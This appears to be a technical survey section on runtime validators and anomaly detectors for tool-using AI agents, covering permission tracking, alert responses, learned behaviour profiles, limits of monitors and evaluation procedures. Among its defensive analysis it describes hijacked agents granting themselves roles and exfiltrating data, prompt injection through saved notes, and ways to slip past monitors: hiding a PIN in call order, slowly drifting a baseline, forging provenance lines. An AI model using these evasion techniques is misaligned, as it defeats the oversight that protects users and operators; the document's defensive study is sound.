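SEAgent also doesn't track permissions across rounds. If a manager asks for a role grant in one round, the graph disappears when the round ends, but the agent keeps the role. A detector for growing permissions therefore needs a record of each grant that lasts as long as the grant is in effect.

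### Properties that outlast a permission

Withdrawing a permission doesn't remove the information the agent obtained with it. If the support agent exports customer records and then loses its administrator role, the records remain in its context, and it can still paste them into an email.

Parkinson and colleagues deal with this by attaching properties to permissions and having the session keep them. Their main example uses three properties: contact with untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate outside. A session may have any two of these, but not all three. *Unsafe Only in Combination* makes the same point about prompt injection, where an untrusted message, a private database and an outbound tool may each be useful alone but together allow data theft.

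```
on a request for permission p:
    deny if properties ∪ properties_of(p) contains all three
    properties = properties ∪ properties_of(p)
on withdrawal of p:
    permissions.remove(p)        (properties stay the same)
```

The set grows when the agent receives a permission, even if the agent never uses it. This is stricter than the banned pairs in *Bounded Agents*, which depend on the actions the agent has taken. Sub-agents inherit the set, and the agent can't clear it by asking for a new session. The set empties only after the program discards the agent's context and the owner starts a new task.

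Each permission is also a short lease that draws by the minute on the agent's budget, which refills slowly. The rate rises with the power of the permission and with repeated requests, which are tracked by a sum that halves every 30 minutes, much like the decaying danger score. The rate is also multiplied by 1.5 if the session already has one of the three properties and by 3 if it has two. A session with two can't gain the third, however much budget remains.

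Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a short simulation of a coding agent that reads a malicious instruction in a public project. The instruction tells it to collect its user's private code and publish it:

1. The agent already has contact with untrusted input. From minute 92, it requests read access to one private repository a minute, and the session gains the property of access to sensitive data.
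2. The cost rises from 3.5 units a minute for the first repository to 49.3 for eight.
3. At minute 96, the agent asks to publish code. That would complete the three properties, so the system refuses.
4. At minute 100, the agent can't afford a ninth repository, and the system asks the owner.
5. Just after minute 110, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight.
6. At minute 125, it asks to publish again. It no longer has access to any private code, but the session keeps the property, so the system refuses again.

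The persistent properties stopped the theft, and the budget limited how much private code the agent could read. The researchers chose the numbers to make the mechanism visible and present the simulation as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how a real agent would behave.

The restriction also blocks some legitimate work. A programmer who wants to move private code into a public project can't do so in a session that has read public comments. A new session doesn't help if it needs the same three properties. Either the owner has to approve an exception, or a trusted program has to clean the material before passing it to a separate session.

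The method also works only if the system controls every permission the agent can use. The token at PocketOS was in a file, so a program that issues permissions would have had no record that the agent had gained one.

### Responding to an alert

After a detector fires, the validator can log the event, slow the agent down, hold the call for a person to review, or end the session. Suppose the decaying score raises an alert at the deletion of C18 in the support-desk session and at the third deletion in the manager's clean-up.

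| Response | Support-desk session | Clean-up of 20 test accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Log only | All three accounts gone by 44 s | Finished in about a minute |
| Wait 60 s before each further deletion | All three gone by 218 s unless somebody steps in | Finished in about 18 minutes |
| Hold for a person | None lost if the person refuses | Waits for one approval, or for 18 |
| End the session | None lost | Two accounts deleted, 18 left |

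Logging is enough when someone can undo the damage afterwards, and it is a sensible way to try out a new detector, but it doesn't prevent an irreversible deletion. Slowing the agent down works if somebody is watching the alerts, since a delay alone doesn't change what the agent eventually does. This delay suits reversible calls where an occasional false alarm is only an annoyance.

The validator can also warn the agent, but a warning works only if the agent heeds it, and the agent may already be following an attacker's instructions. Wang and colleagues compared three ways for ClawSentry to respond to suspicious skill packages. Attacks succeeded in 24.56% of cases when it added a caution to the package's documentation, 10.53% when it gave the agent a safety note while the agent worked, and 8.47% when it refused the package. The difference between the note and the refusal is about one case,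 but both were clearly better than the caution. ClawSentry responded to packages before they were used, so these results are only indirect evidence about alerts in the middle of a session.

Holding the call suits the support desk best, because a person there can quickly find out whether anyone asked for C18's deletion. It becomes less reliable as the number of requests grows. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts may have been harmless, but someone who nearly always clicks "yes" can easily miss a harmful one. In the researchers' simulation, the system combines the requests for 22 more repositories into a single question, which makes the pattern much easier to spot. They also recommend drawing the question from the system's own records, because an attacker may control the agent's explanation.

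SEAgent's version of this prompt includes an option to always allow the same pattern. That reduces interruptions, but it creates a permanent exception in response to one alert. An attacker who gets a hurried user to choose it once can use the same path again without triggering another prompt. An approval is safer if it covers only named accounts and expires when the session ends.

Ending the session gives the strongest protection, but it does the most harm when the alert is false. It can also leave work half done, such as an order that the agent has cancelled but not refunded. An attacker who can trigger alerts on purpose could use this response to keep the agent from working. Ending the session makes most sense when there is strong evidence that someone else controls the agent, for example when the agent keeps trying other ways to do what the validator has refused.

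Stopping the agent doesn't undo what it has already done. At the support desk, the agent would still have its administrator role, and any later session using the same account would start with that role. When the validator ends the session, it should revoke the role and any tokens the agent obtained, and someone should find out where the exported records went.

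## Comparing a session with learned normal behaviour

Rules and hand-set limits only guard against dangers that somebody has thought of. Another approach is to record how an agent behaves in ordinary use and flag any session that doesn't resemble the record. If nobody at the support desk had written a rule against the role grant at 30 s, a validator could still flag it because no earlier session contained a role grant.

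### Runs of three calls

The idea comes from work on Unix programs in the 1990s. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, wanted to detect attacks on privileged programs such as sendmail, which handles email. They recorded each program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as to open a file. They ignored the calls' arguments and stored only which calls followed which within a short window.

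A set of 112 test messages made sendmail issue more than 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls, the database of normal behaviour needed only about 1,500 entries. Each entry was a pair of calls and the distance between them. In three successful attacks on sendmail, 0.3 to 4.2% of the pairs were missing from the database.

Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, stored runs of ten calls instead of pairs. This is stricter, because a run that has never occurred can consist entirely of pairs that have. They also measured how unusual a run was by counting the positions in which it differed from the most similar stored run.

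The same method works on tool calls. Suppose the support desk's ordinary sessions all follow one of these patterns:

```
find, verify, read, refund
find, verify, delete
find, verify, read, delete
```

With runs of three, the profile has four entries: `find, verify, read`; `find, verify, delete`; `verify, read, refund`; and `verify, read, delete`. The table compares them with the session in which the agent deleted three strangers' accounts.

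| Time | Last three calls | In the profile? | Positions that differ from the closest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 s | find, verify, read | yes | 0 |
| 30 s | verify, read, grant | no | 1 |
| 34 s | read, grant, export | no | 3 |
| 38 s | grant, export, delete | no | 2 |
| 41 s | export, delete, delete | no | 2 |
| 44 s | delete, delete, delete | no | 2 |

Five of the six runs are new. A validator that denies any new run would stop the role grant, and one that allows a single difference would still stop the export.

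But the profile ignores arguments, so if the agent verifies C17, reads the orders and deletes only C18, every run is in the profile. And if C17 receives a refund and then asks to close the account, the run `read, refund, delete` is new. It differs from the closest entry in two positions, which is more than the role grant did, so no threshold would allow this legitimate session and deny the role grant.

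Hofmeyr and colleagues measured false alarms for a print program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A profile built from 700 print jobs produced about one false alarm per hundred jobs, or two a day. Doubling the number of jobs in the profile halved the rate. Some of the alarms were caused by real faults, such as a full disk, that an administrator would want to know about.

This method is likely to work less well for agents. Forrest and colleagues expected short runs of system calls to be stable because a program's code doesn't change and makes its calls at fixed places. An agent has no such code, and its model can call tools in a different order each time. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) notes that the older collections of system-call data contain no agent sessions, so the error rates measured on them can't be carried over to agents.

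### AgentGuardian's graph of permitted paths

A run of three calls also leaves out everything earlier, so once the agent has read three sets of orders, the verification is no longer in the window. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns which calls may follow which, and also what must have come before each call at any point since the session began.

Their system records the agent's calls during a staging period, when users give it ordinary tasks. It permits one tool to follow another only if this happened in at least one recorded run. For an agent that researches a topic, the learned graph looks like this in simplified form:

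| Tool | Calls that must come before it | Calls that may come next |
|---|---|---|
| List files | none | read a file |
| Read a file | list files, then any number of reads | read a file, search the web |
| Search the web | list files, at least one read, then any number of searches | search the web, create a directory |

An agent that searches the web before reading a file has left the permitted paths. This could be a sign of an attack, or it could happen because the folder is empty.

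AgentGuardian also learns patterns for the arguments and ranges for numbers such as the time of day, the length of the input and the processing time. It groups similar inputs and has Claude Sonnet 4.5 condense them into text patterns. These patterns need checking by hand. One that Abaev and colleagues print is meant to confine the file reader to two folders, Cars and AI, but its last alternative accepts any relative path without spaces that ends in ".txt".

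The system was tested with GPT-4.1 on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. Each had 60 ordinary requests for staging, another 40 for testing, and 10 misleading requests.

| Application | Misleading requests missed | Ordinary requests wrongly rejected | Ordinary requests spoiled by the model's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 0 of 10 | 5 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
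| IT support | 2 of 10 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

The paper reports a false rejection rate of 10%. This excludes the cases in the last column, where AgentGuardian correctly rejected a call because the model had invented a file name or proposed an irrelevant tool. Including those cases, users had problems with 14 of 80 ordinary requests. Half of the false rejections involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and the rest followed a workflow that hadn't come up during staging.

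The 10% miss rate is very uncertain because the test had only 20 misleading requests, and the true rate could be around 30%. It also isn't clear how much the graph contributed, since a stateless check of the arguments could catch some of the printed examples, such as an email address with two @ signs and a request to run a command that lists every user on the network.

More staging runs can narrow the profile's argument patterns. For one tool, these patterns accepted any text with 10 examples and became much narrower with 60. The profile's graph, by contrast, can only gain paths as runs are added, unless someone removes the rare ones.

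### Distance from a user's habits

A profile can also describe a session with statistics that ignore the order of calls. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) added a detector based on such a profile to a system that checks each call against a plan generated from the user's request. The detector was meant to detect account takeovers.

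It looks at the last 20 events and calculates:

- the share of calls that went to each tool
- how varied each tool's arguments were
- the mean, variance and two measures of shape for the times between calls
- the mean, trend and variance of the plan check's last 50 verdicts, scored from 0 for a blocked call to 1 for a clearly permitted one

With the support desk's seven tools, this would give 7 + 7 + 4 + 3 = 21 numbers. None of them depends directly on the order of the tool calls, so the detector can't tell "verify, then delete" from "delete, then verify" if the timing and verdicts are the same.

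To decide how unusual the numbers are, the detector uses the Mahalanobis distance:

```
D = √( (x − m)ᵀ (S + λI)⁻¹ (x − m) )
```

Here x is the list of current numbers and m is the list of their usual averages. The covariance matrix S describes how much each number normally varies and which numbers tend to rise and fall together. The small constant λ, multiplied by the identity matrix I, keeps the calculation stable when a number has hardly varied in the past. With a single number and no λ, D is the number of standard deviations between x and its average.

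The formula is more useful when two behaviours are correlated. Suppose verifications and deletions each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, because the agent usually verifies a customer before deleting an account. If both are 2 above average, D is 2.1 (ignoring λ), which suggests a busy day. If deletions are 2 above average and verifications are 2 below, D is 6.3. The Euclidean distance would be 2.8 in both cases.

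Shavit compared two ways of getting the averages. The within-session baseline needs no earlier data, but it is inactive before event 20, so it would never have scored the eight calls at the support desk. It also updates after each event, so if a takeover lasts long enough, the intruder's behaviour becomes part of what counts as normal. The cross-session baseline avoids both problems by using the same user's earlier sessions, but a new user has none.

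AgentDojo's tasks are too short for this kind of test, so Shavit joined 20 to 30 of them into sessions of about 51 calls. Twelve simulated users had different mixes of email, calendar and file tasks and worked at different speeds. In a splice, another user takes over partway through. In a drift, the mix of tasks changes gradually. In a hijack, injected instructions cause harmful calls within an otherwise normal session.

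The table shows the percentage of attack events each method flagged when it also flagged 5% of honest ones. Guessing would score 5.

| Method | Splice | Drift | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan check alone | 5.3 | 5.0 | 76.2 |
| Within-session baseline | 11.9 | 14.9 | 11.4 |
| Cross-session baseline | 24.2 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| Cross-session baseline with earlier verdicts | 19.5 | 9.1 | 12.1 |

The plan check found most hijacked calls but was no better than chance at detecting takeovers, because an intruder's requests produce new plans and the agent's calls fit those plans. The behavioural detectors did better than chance on takeovers, but not by enough to rely on. A 5% false alarm rate per event means two or three false alarms in a typical session. In shorter sessions of about 20 calls, the within-session baseline was active for only 10% of events and performed close to chance.

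Adding the history of verdicts made the cross-session detector worse at finding splices and drifts, because the verdicts contain no information about who is asking. It helped with hijacks, but the plan check's verdict on the current call detected them far better. The history made no detectable difference for the hijacked calls that the plan check had let through, although there were only 59 of these. The simulated users had overlapping tasks, so real people with more distinctive habits might be easier to tell apart.

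The plan check also uses some history, since a plan can require one step before another. On recorded AgentDojo runs with the older GPT-4o, a list of permitted tools reduced the attack success rate from 45.7% to 10.2%, and limits on arguments reduced it to 5.5%. Requiring steps in the right order lowered it to 3.3% but raised the share of ordinary tasks with a blocked call from 16.2% to 31.1%.

Shavit's preferred version therefore drops the order requirements and exempts calls that only look up the user's own data. It blocked at least one call in 8.8% of ordinary tasks. It let 4.3% of attacks reach their harmful step, compared with 2.0% for the full design. All of these attack figures depend on the assumption that the agent doesn't look for another route after a refusal. In a live trial with GPT-5.2, none of 20 attacks succeeded even without a defence, so the trial couldn't show whether the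 defence reduces successful attacks.

### New tasks look like attacks

A learned profile covers the tasks in its training sessions. Agents are useful partly because people can give them new tasks, and a new task often needs a new combination of tools.

Zavrak (2026) measured how much this matters in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*. The detectors were trained on sessions from RAS-Eval, a collection of 80 tasks, with each session labelled by whether it contained an attack. The score below is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen attacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

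| Information used | Test tasks also in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names, response lengths and a code for the arguments | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Text of the arguments and responses | 0.992 | 0.891 |

With the first kind of information, the detector had largely learned which tools belonged to which task, even though, unlike a profile of normal behaviour, it had examples of attacks to learn from. However, RAS-Eval is a hard test for such a detector because its attacks mostly alter arguments and responses, not the choice of tools.

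Using the text helped a great deal, and a simpler type of model raised the score on new tasks to 0.975. But the support desk's problem remains difficult, because replacing C17 with C18 barely changes the text. In one test, a detector that used the text caught 86.9% of attacks that altered both arguments and responses, but 36.8% of the 57 that altered only arguments. Zavrak's detectors also need the complete session, so they can help an investigator afterwards but can't block a call.

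A company can keep a separate profile for each type of task. *TraceAegis* (2025) builds profiles from the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, which a company can collect at a gateway without access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. According to Zavrak, it scores above 0.94 out of 1 on a measure that combines misses and false alarms, but somebody has to supply labelled templates for each scenario, which brings back much of the work of writing rules.

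### Model updates and bad training runs

A model update can change an agent's behaviour even when its tasks stay the same. The new model may skip a lookup, read several files before acting, or use a different tool for the same job. Forrest and colleagues kept a separate database for each software version and configuration. An agent should likewise have a separate profile for each combination of model, tools and standing instructions.

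It is hard to say how much a model update matters in practice. When Abaev and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the model's errors spoiled 24 ordinary requests instead of 4 for the research assistant, and 13 instead of 2 for IT support. They found that such errors also get into the recorded runs and make the learned policies worse. On the other hand, Zavrak couldn't identify sessions run by GLM-4-Flash from tool names and similar data. The sensible precaution is to rerun the staging tasks with the new model and count how many sessions the old profile flags.

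Staging runs can also contain behaviour the profile is meant to catch. If the agent grants itself a role in one of the 60 runs, the graph includes that step and the validator will permit it. Abaev and colleagues assume that nothing misleading happens during staging, but they allow for removing rare behaviour by hand or with a minimum frequency. A minimum frequency also removes legitimate but rare workflows, and it keeps bad behaviour that is common. If the agent reads orders before verifying the customer in half of its runs, the profile will include that sequence as normal.

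Hofmeyr and colleagues had the same problem with live systems. They could rule out the one print-program attack they knew of, because it required 1,000 print jobs in quick succession and nobody printed more than 200 in a day. In other cases, they suggest watching the system very carefully while recording, or recording in an isolated environment, though this will probably miss some normal behaviour.

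Updating the profile continuously avoids some false alarms after a change, but it lets an attacker move the baseline. Suppose the validator flags any session that exports more than 1.5 times the average number of records, and then updates the average:

```
limit   = 1.5 × average
average = 0.9 × average + 0.1 × (records exported in the latest session)
```

The average starts at 100 records. An attacker who always exports the maximum allowed raises the average by 5% each session. After 50 sessions the average is above 1,100 and the limit above 1,700, and no session has raised an alarm. A fixed cap of 500 records would have stopped the attacker at the 26th session. The company could also keep the original profile and compare the updated one with it every month, so that a person can see the growth and decide whether it is justified.

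## What these checks catch, what they miss and how to test them

A validator has to decide before the next call runs, using only its records up to that point. This makes some protections impossible however good the rules are, whether a person writes them or a program learns them from past sessions.

### Rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) asked which rules a program can enforce if it can only watch another program run and stop it. He proved that every violation of such a rule happens at a definite step, after which nothing the watched program does can make the run acceptable. A validator usually refuses one call instead of ending the run, but Schneider found that this doesn't let a monitor enforce any more rules.

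"Never delete an account before its customer passes verification" meets the condition. If the agent deletes C18's account before C18 passes verification, that call breaks the rule, and verifying C18 afterwards doesn't repair it. The validator can wait for that call and refuse it.

A monitor can't enforce a rule such as "Complete the customer's refund." However long the agent has delayed, it could still issue the refund at the next step, so the rule is never definitely broken while the session continues. Stopping the agent would only guarantee that the customer gets no refund. In Schneider's example, a customer pays for a service. A monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except providing that service, but the seller can comply by doing nothing. Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in Sapien. If a prompt injection makes the agent abandon its task, there is no forbidden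 call to block.

A deadline seems to help, because "refund within an hour" is definitely broken when the hour ends. But the event that breaks it is the passing of time, which no monitor can stop. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, therefore separate the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three units of time.
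- Every request must lead to a delivery within three units of time.

A monitor can enforce the login rule by refusing logins until enough time has passed, but it can't enforce the delivery rule, because refusing actions doesn't produce a delivery. Similarly, the support desk's validator can impose a waiting period between an email change and a deletion, but it can only alert someone if a refund is late.

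Basin and colleagues add that most systems can observe changes to roles and permissions but not prevent them. If an administrator grants the agent a role from a separate console, the validator can't block the grant. The validator can still refuse later calls that depend on the role if the console reports the change.

### The same trace from a manager and an attacker

Suppose a manager asks the agent to delete 20 test accounts, and on another day an attacker hijacks the agent and has it delete 20 customers' accounts. If the trace contains only the tool calls, and the account numbers don't show which accounts are for testing, no rule can distinguish the two sessions, so the validator must block both or allow both. A better threshold or a more capable model wouldn't solve this.

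The company has to record something more, such as an authenticated instruction that names the 20 accounts. This still fails if the attacker has stolen the manager's login, because the instruction looks genuine and the traces match again. The manager can also make a mistake. Tiffany and colleagues point out that Sapien has no basis for rejecting a user's request to delete the wrong file. A separate confirmation or an undo period would help more than another rule about history.

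The extra evidence must also come from a source entitled to give it. In an example by Zhou and Zhang, an agent has permission to send a report to one partner contact. A trusted directory may identify that contact as Alice, because this only fills in a detail of the permission. A request in a document to copy in Bob can't authorize the agent to do so, because adding him would expand the permission. Limiting the source to a "yes" or "no" doesn't help, because one "yes" from the wrong source could release a confidential draft.

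*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily an attacker can forge such evidence. It tested a simple check of where a value, such as a payee, came from. One planted line defeated the check in 94 to 99% of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the lookup that produced it stopped this attack without reducing detection or causing more alerts on legitimate runs.

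### Order and influence

At the support desk, the agent read an order note at 9 s and granted itself a role at 30 s. The note may or may not have caused the grant. To find out, an investigator would need to know what the agent would have done if the note had been blank. As Schneider pointed out about information flow in general, whether one value influenced another depends partly on what happens in other possible runs, and a monitor observes only the actual run.

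Monitors meant to prevent leaks therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as "send nothing after reading a file", which also blocks unrelated messages. After an incident, an investigator can do better by rerunning the session without the note. This takes several runs because a model's choices vary from one run to the next.

The number of steps between two events is also a poor guide to how closely they are connected. Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, compare two graphs of the same session. The sequence graph has an arrow from each event to the next. The influence graph keeps those arrows and adds one for each of these recorded links:

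- from a write to stored data to a later read of it
- from a result that contains an identifier, such as a transaction number, to a later call that uses it
- from a model's message to the tool calls it issued in that message
- from a tool call to its result

The sequence distance between two events is the number of arrows between them in the sequence graph. The influence distance is the length of the shortest path in the influence graph, and the gap is the difference between the two. Here is a simple example:

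| Step | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 | The agent reads a document with a planted instruction |
| 6 | It saves the instruction in a note |
| 7–23 | It does other work |
| 24 | It reads the note |
| 25 | It sends an email |

The sequence distance from the document to the email is 20. The influence distance is 3, because an arrow leads directly from the saved note to the later reading of it. The gap is therefore 17. A rule that checked only the ten calls before the email would miss the document.

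Hossain and Haldar recorded 360 long sessions with four models and found 454 pairs of an injected text and a later sensitive action. The influence distance was shorter than the sequence distance in 96.9% of pairs. The median sequence distance was 23, the median influence distance was 12, and the median gap between the two was 9. When they left out the links between calls and their results, which are the most debatable, 91.0% of pairs still had a gap, but the median gap fell to 3. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, only 33.8% of 231 pairs had a gap. Those sessions are much shorter, with a median sequence distance of 5, and the agent can't save notes in them.

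A short path doesn't prove influence either. Because the influence graph keeps every arrow from the sequence graph, a path leads from the injected text to every later action. The graph can also make the text seem more distant than it is, because the document from step 5 may still be in the model's transcript at step 25 even if the agent never saved a note.

Hossain and Haldar also found that the gap was not a statistically significant predictor of which attacks succeeded (p = 0.088). They tested 274 pairs from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, controlling for the number of steps, attack type and model. The choice of model mattered far more. Attacks succeeded in 68.9% of GPT-4o sessions and in no Claude Sonnet 4.6 sessions.

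The paper also simulated a validator that blocks a sensitive action if untrusted text is within a certain distance of the action. The table shows how many more actions the validator blocked when it used influence distance instead of sequence distance. The test included 201 attack actions and 73 legitimate ones.

| Distance limit | Additional attack actions blocked | Additional legitimate actions blocked |
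|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 23 | 3 |
| 8 | 48 | 15 |
| 10 | 71 | 34 |

With a limit of 2 or 3, the influence graph appears to help without a downside, but five additional blocks could be chance. With a limit of 10, it blocks an additional 35% of the attack actions and 47% of the legitimate ones, so it does more harm than good. Distance seems more useful for choosing which sessions a person should review than for blocking calls. When deciding whether to block a payment, it is better to check whether the payee came from an approved source, however many steps ago that was.

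### Effects that leave no event

Schneider warned that the rule "send nothing after reading a file" works only if the monitor recognises every way to send a message, including obscure ones. An agent with a terminal has many ways to send one, and if it does so from inside a script, the trace may not show it.

An ordinary tool can have effects that its name and arguments don't show. Zhou and Zhang describe tools that access additional resources, pass data to another service or schedule an action for later. An update can add such an effect without changing how the agent calls the tool. For example, if the tool's supplier started sending customer data to an outside company, a call to create_report(C17) would look the same in the trace as it did before.

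One proposal is to give each tool an effect contract, which lists what the tool may read, send and change. The validator would compare this list with the user's permissions before each call. It will miss any effect the contract omits, and it may block legitimate work if the contract lists an effect the tool can't have. For services whose code outsiders can't inspect, the proposal includes running the tool in isolation and observing its network traffic and the data it returns. The company would have to repeat this after every update.

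A restriction can also disappear when one system passes a permission to another. Suppose a user allows the agent to send one summary to Alice, and the company's software turns this into a credential with only the permission "may send mail". The mail service can check the credential correctly and still deliver the summary to Bob.

The company may have no record of the calls unless it logs them itself. Narayan and colleagues note that the MCP standard doesn't require anyone to log tool calls.

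Permitted calls can carry a hidden message. Tiffany and colleagues mention that a hijacked agent could leak information through the timing or order of its calls. Eight permitted lookups can occur in 40,320 orders, more than enough to encode a four-digit PIN. The attacker would need to see the order, for example by running the server that receives the lookups. Requiring a fixed order would close this channel, but the agent could then no longer adapt its work to what it finds.

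### Harm that no rule covers

Tool calls can cause harm even when none of them is forbidden. Kekatos and colleagues cite success rates above 90% for attacks made up of individually harmless calls.

Some harm comes from what a message says. If an agent verifies C17, reads the right order and then wrongly tells the customer that the warranty has expired, only comparing the message with the order record would reveal the error.

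Rules also miss harm that builds up over a longer period than they cover. A limit of 100 exported records per session allows 4,000 records over 40 sessions. Adding a monthly limit of 500 per user would reduce this, but it would also block an accountant who exports 600 records at the end of every month. An agent can also stay just below every limit, so limits can only reduce the damage done before somebody notices.

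### What five general rules caught

Kekatos and colleagues tested how far a few general rules can go. Each of their five rules requires an earlier approval for one type of action:

- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- moving money
- sending data out
- changing a device or a configuration

The rules were applied to recorded sessions, with no agent running. In AgentDojo sessions with the older model GPT-4o, at least one rule fired in 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks and 29.3% of 123 legitimate sessions.

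The rules could use session history, but the recorded AgentDojo sessions contain almost none for them to use. The sessions contain no approvals, so the rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment. In banking tasks, the rules fired in 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of legitimate sessions. In travel tasks, where payments and exports are rare, they fired in 16.5% of successful attacks and 11.1% of legitimate sessions.

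In the study, a rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, typically one call earlier. It fired at that call in 17.7% and never fired in 29.9%. An alert at the harmful call is early enough to block it if a validator checks calls before they run, but too late if a program reads completed calls from a log.

The 52.4% figure probably overstates how often the rules detected an attack early. The agent was also working on the user's own task in these sessions, and in banking that task often triggers the rules by itself. A legitimate payment made before the attack therefore probably triggered some of the early alerts.

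Small errors in classifying tools also affected the results. The text pattern "ack", intended to recognise approvals, also matched the names of unrelated Slack tools, and the validator classed some read-only tools as approvals or payments. Correcting these errors raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1% and lowered the share of legitimate sessions flagged from 31.7% to 29.3%. A company should therefore check how its validator classifies each tool before interpreting test results.

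### Nine true alerts and a thousand false ones

A detector can be accurate and still produce mostly false alerts, because harmful sessions are rare. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 sessions are harmful, and that a detector flags 90% of harmful sessions and 1% of legitimate ones. It raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (1% of 99,990), so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts are true.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this calculation to attacks on computer networks. If p is the share of sessions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then:

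```
share of alerts that are true = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)
```

The table shows how the result changes with the false alarm rate when detection stays at 90%.

| False alarm rate | False alerts | True alerts | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.009% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

For half the alerts to be true, the detector can flag only 9 of the 99,990 legitimate sessions, or about 1 in 11,000. If the detector found all ten harmful sessions but still flagged 1% of legitimate ones, the share of true alerts would rise only from 0.9% to 1%.

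Axelsson assumed a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even with perfect detection, the false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alerts to be true. He expected most operators to stop trusting a system if half its alerts were false, although he based this on studies of power stations, factories and ships. The anomaly detectors he reviewed had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. Those systems are now decades old, but the same arithmetic applies to any detector.

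A false alarm rate of 1% per call is much worse than 1% per session. If each session has 20 calls and the errors are independent, about 18% of legitimate sessions will have at least one false alarm.

It also depends on which sessions the detector examines. Suppose only 1,000 of the 100,000 sessions include a deletion, and all ten harmful sessions are among them. If the detector runs only on those 1,000, a 1% false alarm rate produces about 10 false alerts alongside the 9 true ones. The company would miss harm that doesn't involve a deletion, and the false alarm rate may be higher among sessions with deletions than elsewhere. Still, focusing on irreversible calls is probably the easiest way to make alerts worth reading.

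Whether 1,000 false alerts are too many depends on what happens after each one. Reviewing all 1,009 alerts at five minutes each would take about 84 hours, which might be worthwhile if each of the nine true alerts saved a production database. A false alarm from a prerequisite rule needs no human review if the agent can complete the missing verification and try again.

### Public collections of labelled sessions

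A company can begin testing with public data. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) uses six labelled collections of agent sessions: R-Judge, TraceSafe, ATBench, ASSEBench, OpenAgentSafety and runs made in AgentDojo. Each collection follows its own safety policy, so a session that counts as unsafe in one might count as safe in another. *RePolicy* (2026) gives figures for ATBench and AgentHazard, *StepGuard* (2026) describes ASSEBench, and *UniGuard* (2026) describes PolicyGuardBench.

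| Collection | Labelled sessions | Use and limits |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | About 36,700 published runs | Separate labels for the attack's success and the user's task; few legitimate runs per model |
| STAC | 483 attack chains | No legitimate sessions |
| R-Judge | Safe and unsafe records | Includes smart-home and phone tasks |
| ATBench | 500 safe and 500 unsafe | Long sessions in which harm may appear only after several plausible steps |
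| AgentHazard | 2,653 unsafe | No safe sessions, so it can't measure false alarms |
| ASSEBench | Annotated sessions from varied applications | Covers safety and security risks |
| PolicyGuardBench | Sessions paired with a stated policy | Tests whether a session broke that policy |

STAC, ATBench and AgentHazard all include labelled sessions in which harmless-looking calls build up to an attack, so Narayan and colleagues' claim that no benchmark has them seems too strong. But Kekatos and colleagues found that AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge never record times and rarely record approvals, so testing rate limits and expiry rules on these three requires adding invented times.

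*BLINDSPOT* (2026) records more of what a history check needs, including the state of each authorisation and the conditions of each policy. It also marks a session as indeterminate if a technical failure prevented a clear outcome, which is better than counting it as safe.

Harmful sessions are far more common in these collections than in ordinary use. On ATBench, a detector that catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones would raise 450 true alerts and 5 false ones, so 99% of its alerts would be true. In the example with ten harmful sessions among 100,000, less than 1% of the same detector's alerts would be true. Public collections are useful for finding misses, but a company needs its own sessions to estimate how many alerts its staff will receive. *ATBench* (2026) notes that real sessions can be expensive, sensitive or unsafe to collect at scale, so researchers often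 generate sessions instead.

### A test procedure

A company can test a validator in seven steps:

1. Replay recorded legitimate sessions through the validator with their original order, results and times, but without running the tools. Include rare work such as bulk clean-ups and month-end exports.
2. Add harmful sessions. Real ones are scarce, so stage them in a copy of the system that contains invented customers.
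3. Label each session as a whole, and mark the first harmful call that nobody can undo.
4. Vary the thresholds. Use some of the sessions to choose them and keep the others for the final measurement.
5. At each threshold, count the legitimate sessions with an alert per 1,000, and record whether the first alert in each harmful session came before the irreversible call ran.
6. Run the validator on live sessions in logging mode, where it records its verdicts but blocks nothing.
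7. Turn on blocking for one rule at a time, starting with irreversible calls.

People labeling the sessions should judge each one from the user's request and the final state of the database, without seeing the validator's verdict. If they judge by the validator's own rules, they will repeat any mistake in those rules. They should also read some sessions in full to check that the labels mean what they expect. Hossain and Haldar found that "true" meant a successful attack in AgentDojo's banking tasks but a secure session in their own tasks, so their conversion had at first reversed all the banking labels.

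The final measurement should include sessions from tasks that weren't used to choose the thresholds. Otherwise, it shows only how the validator handles tasks it was tuned on.

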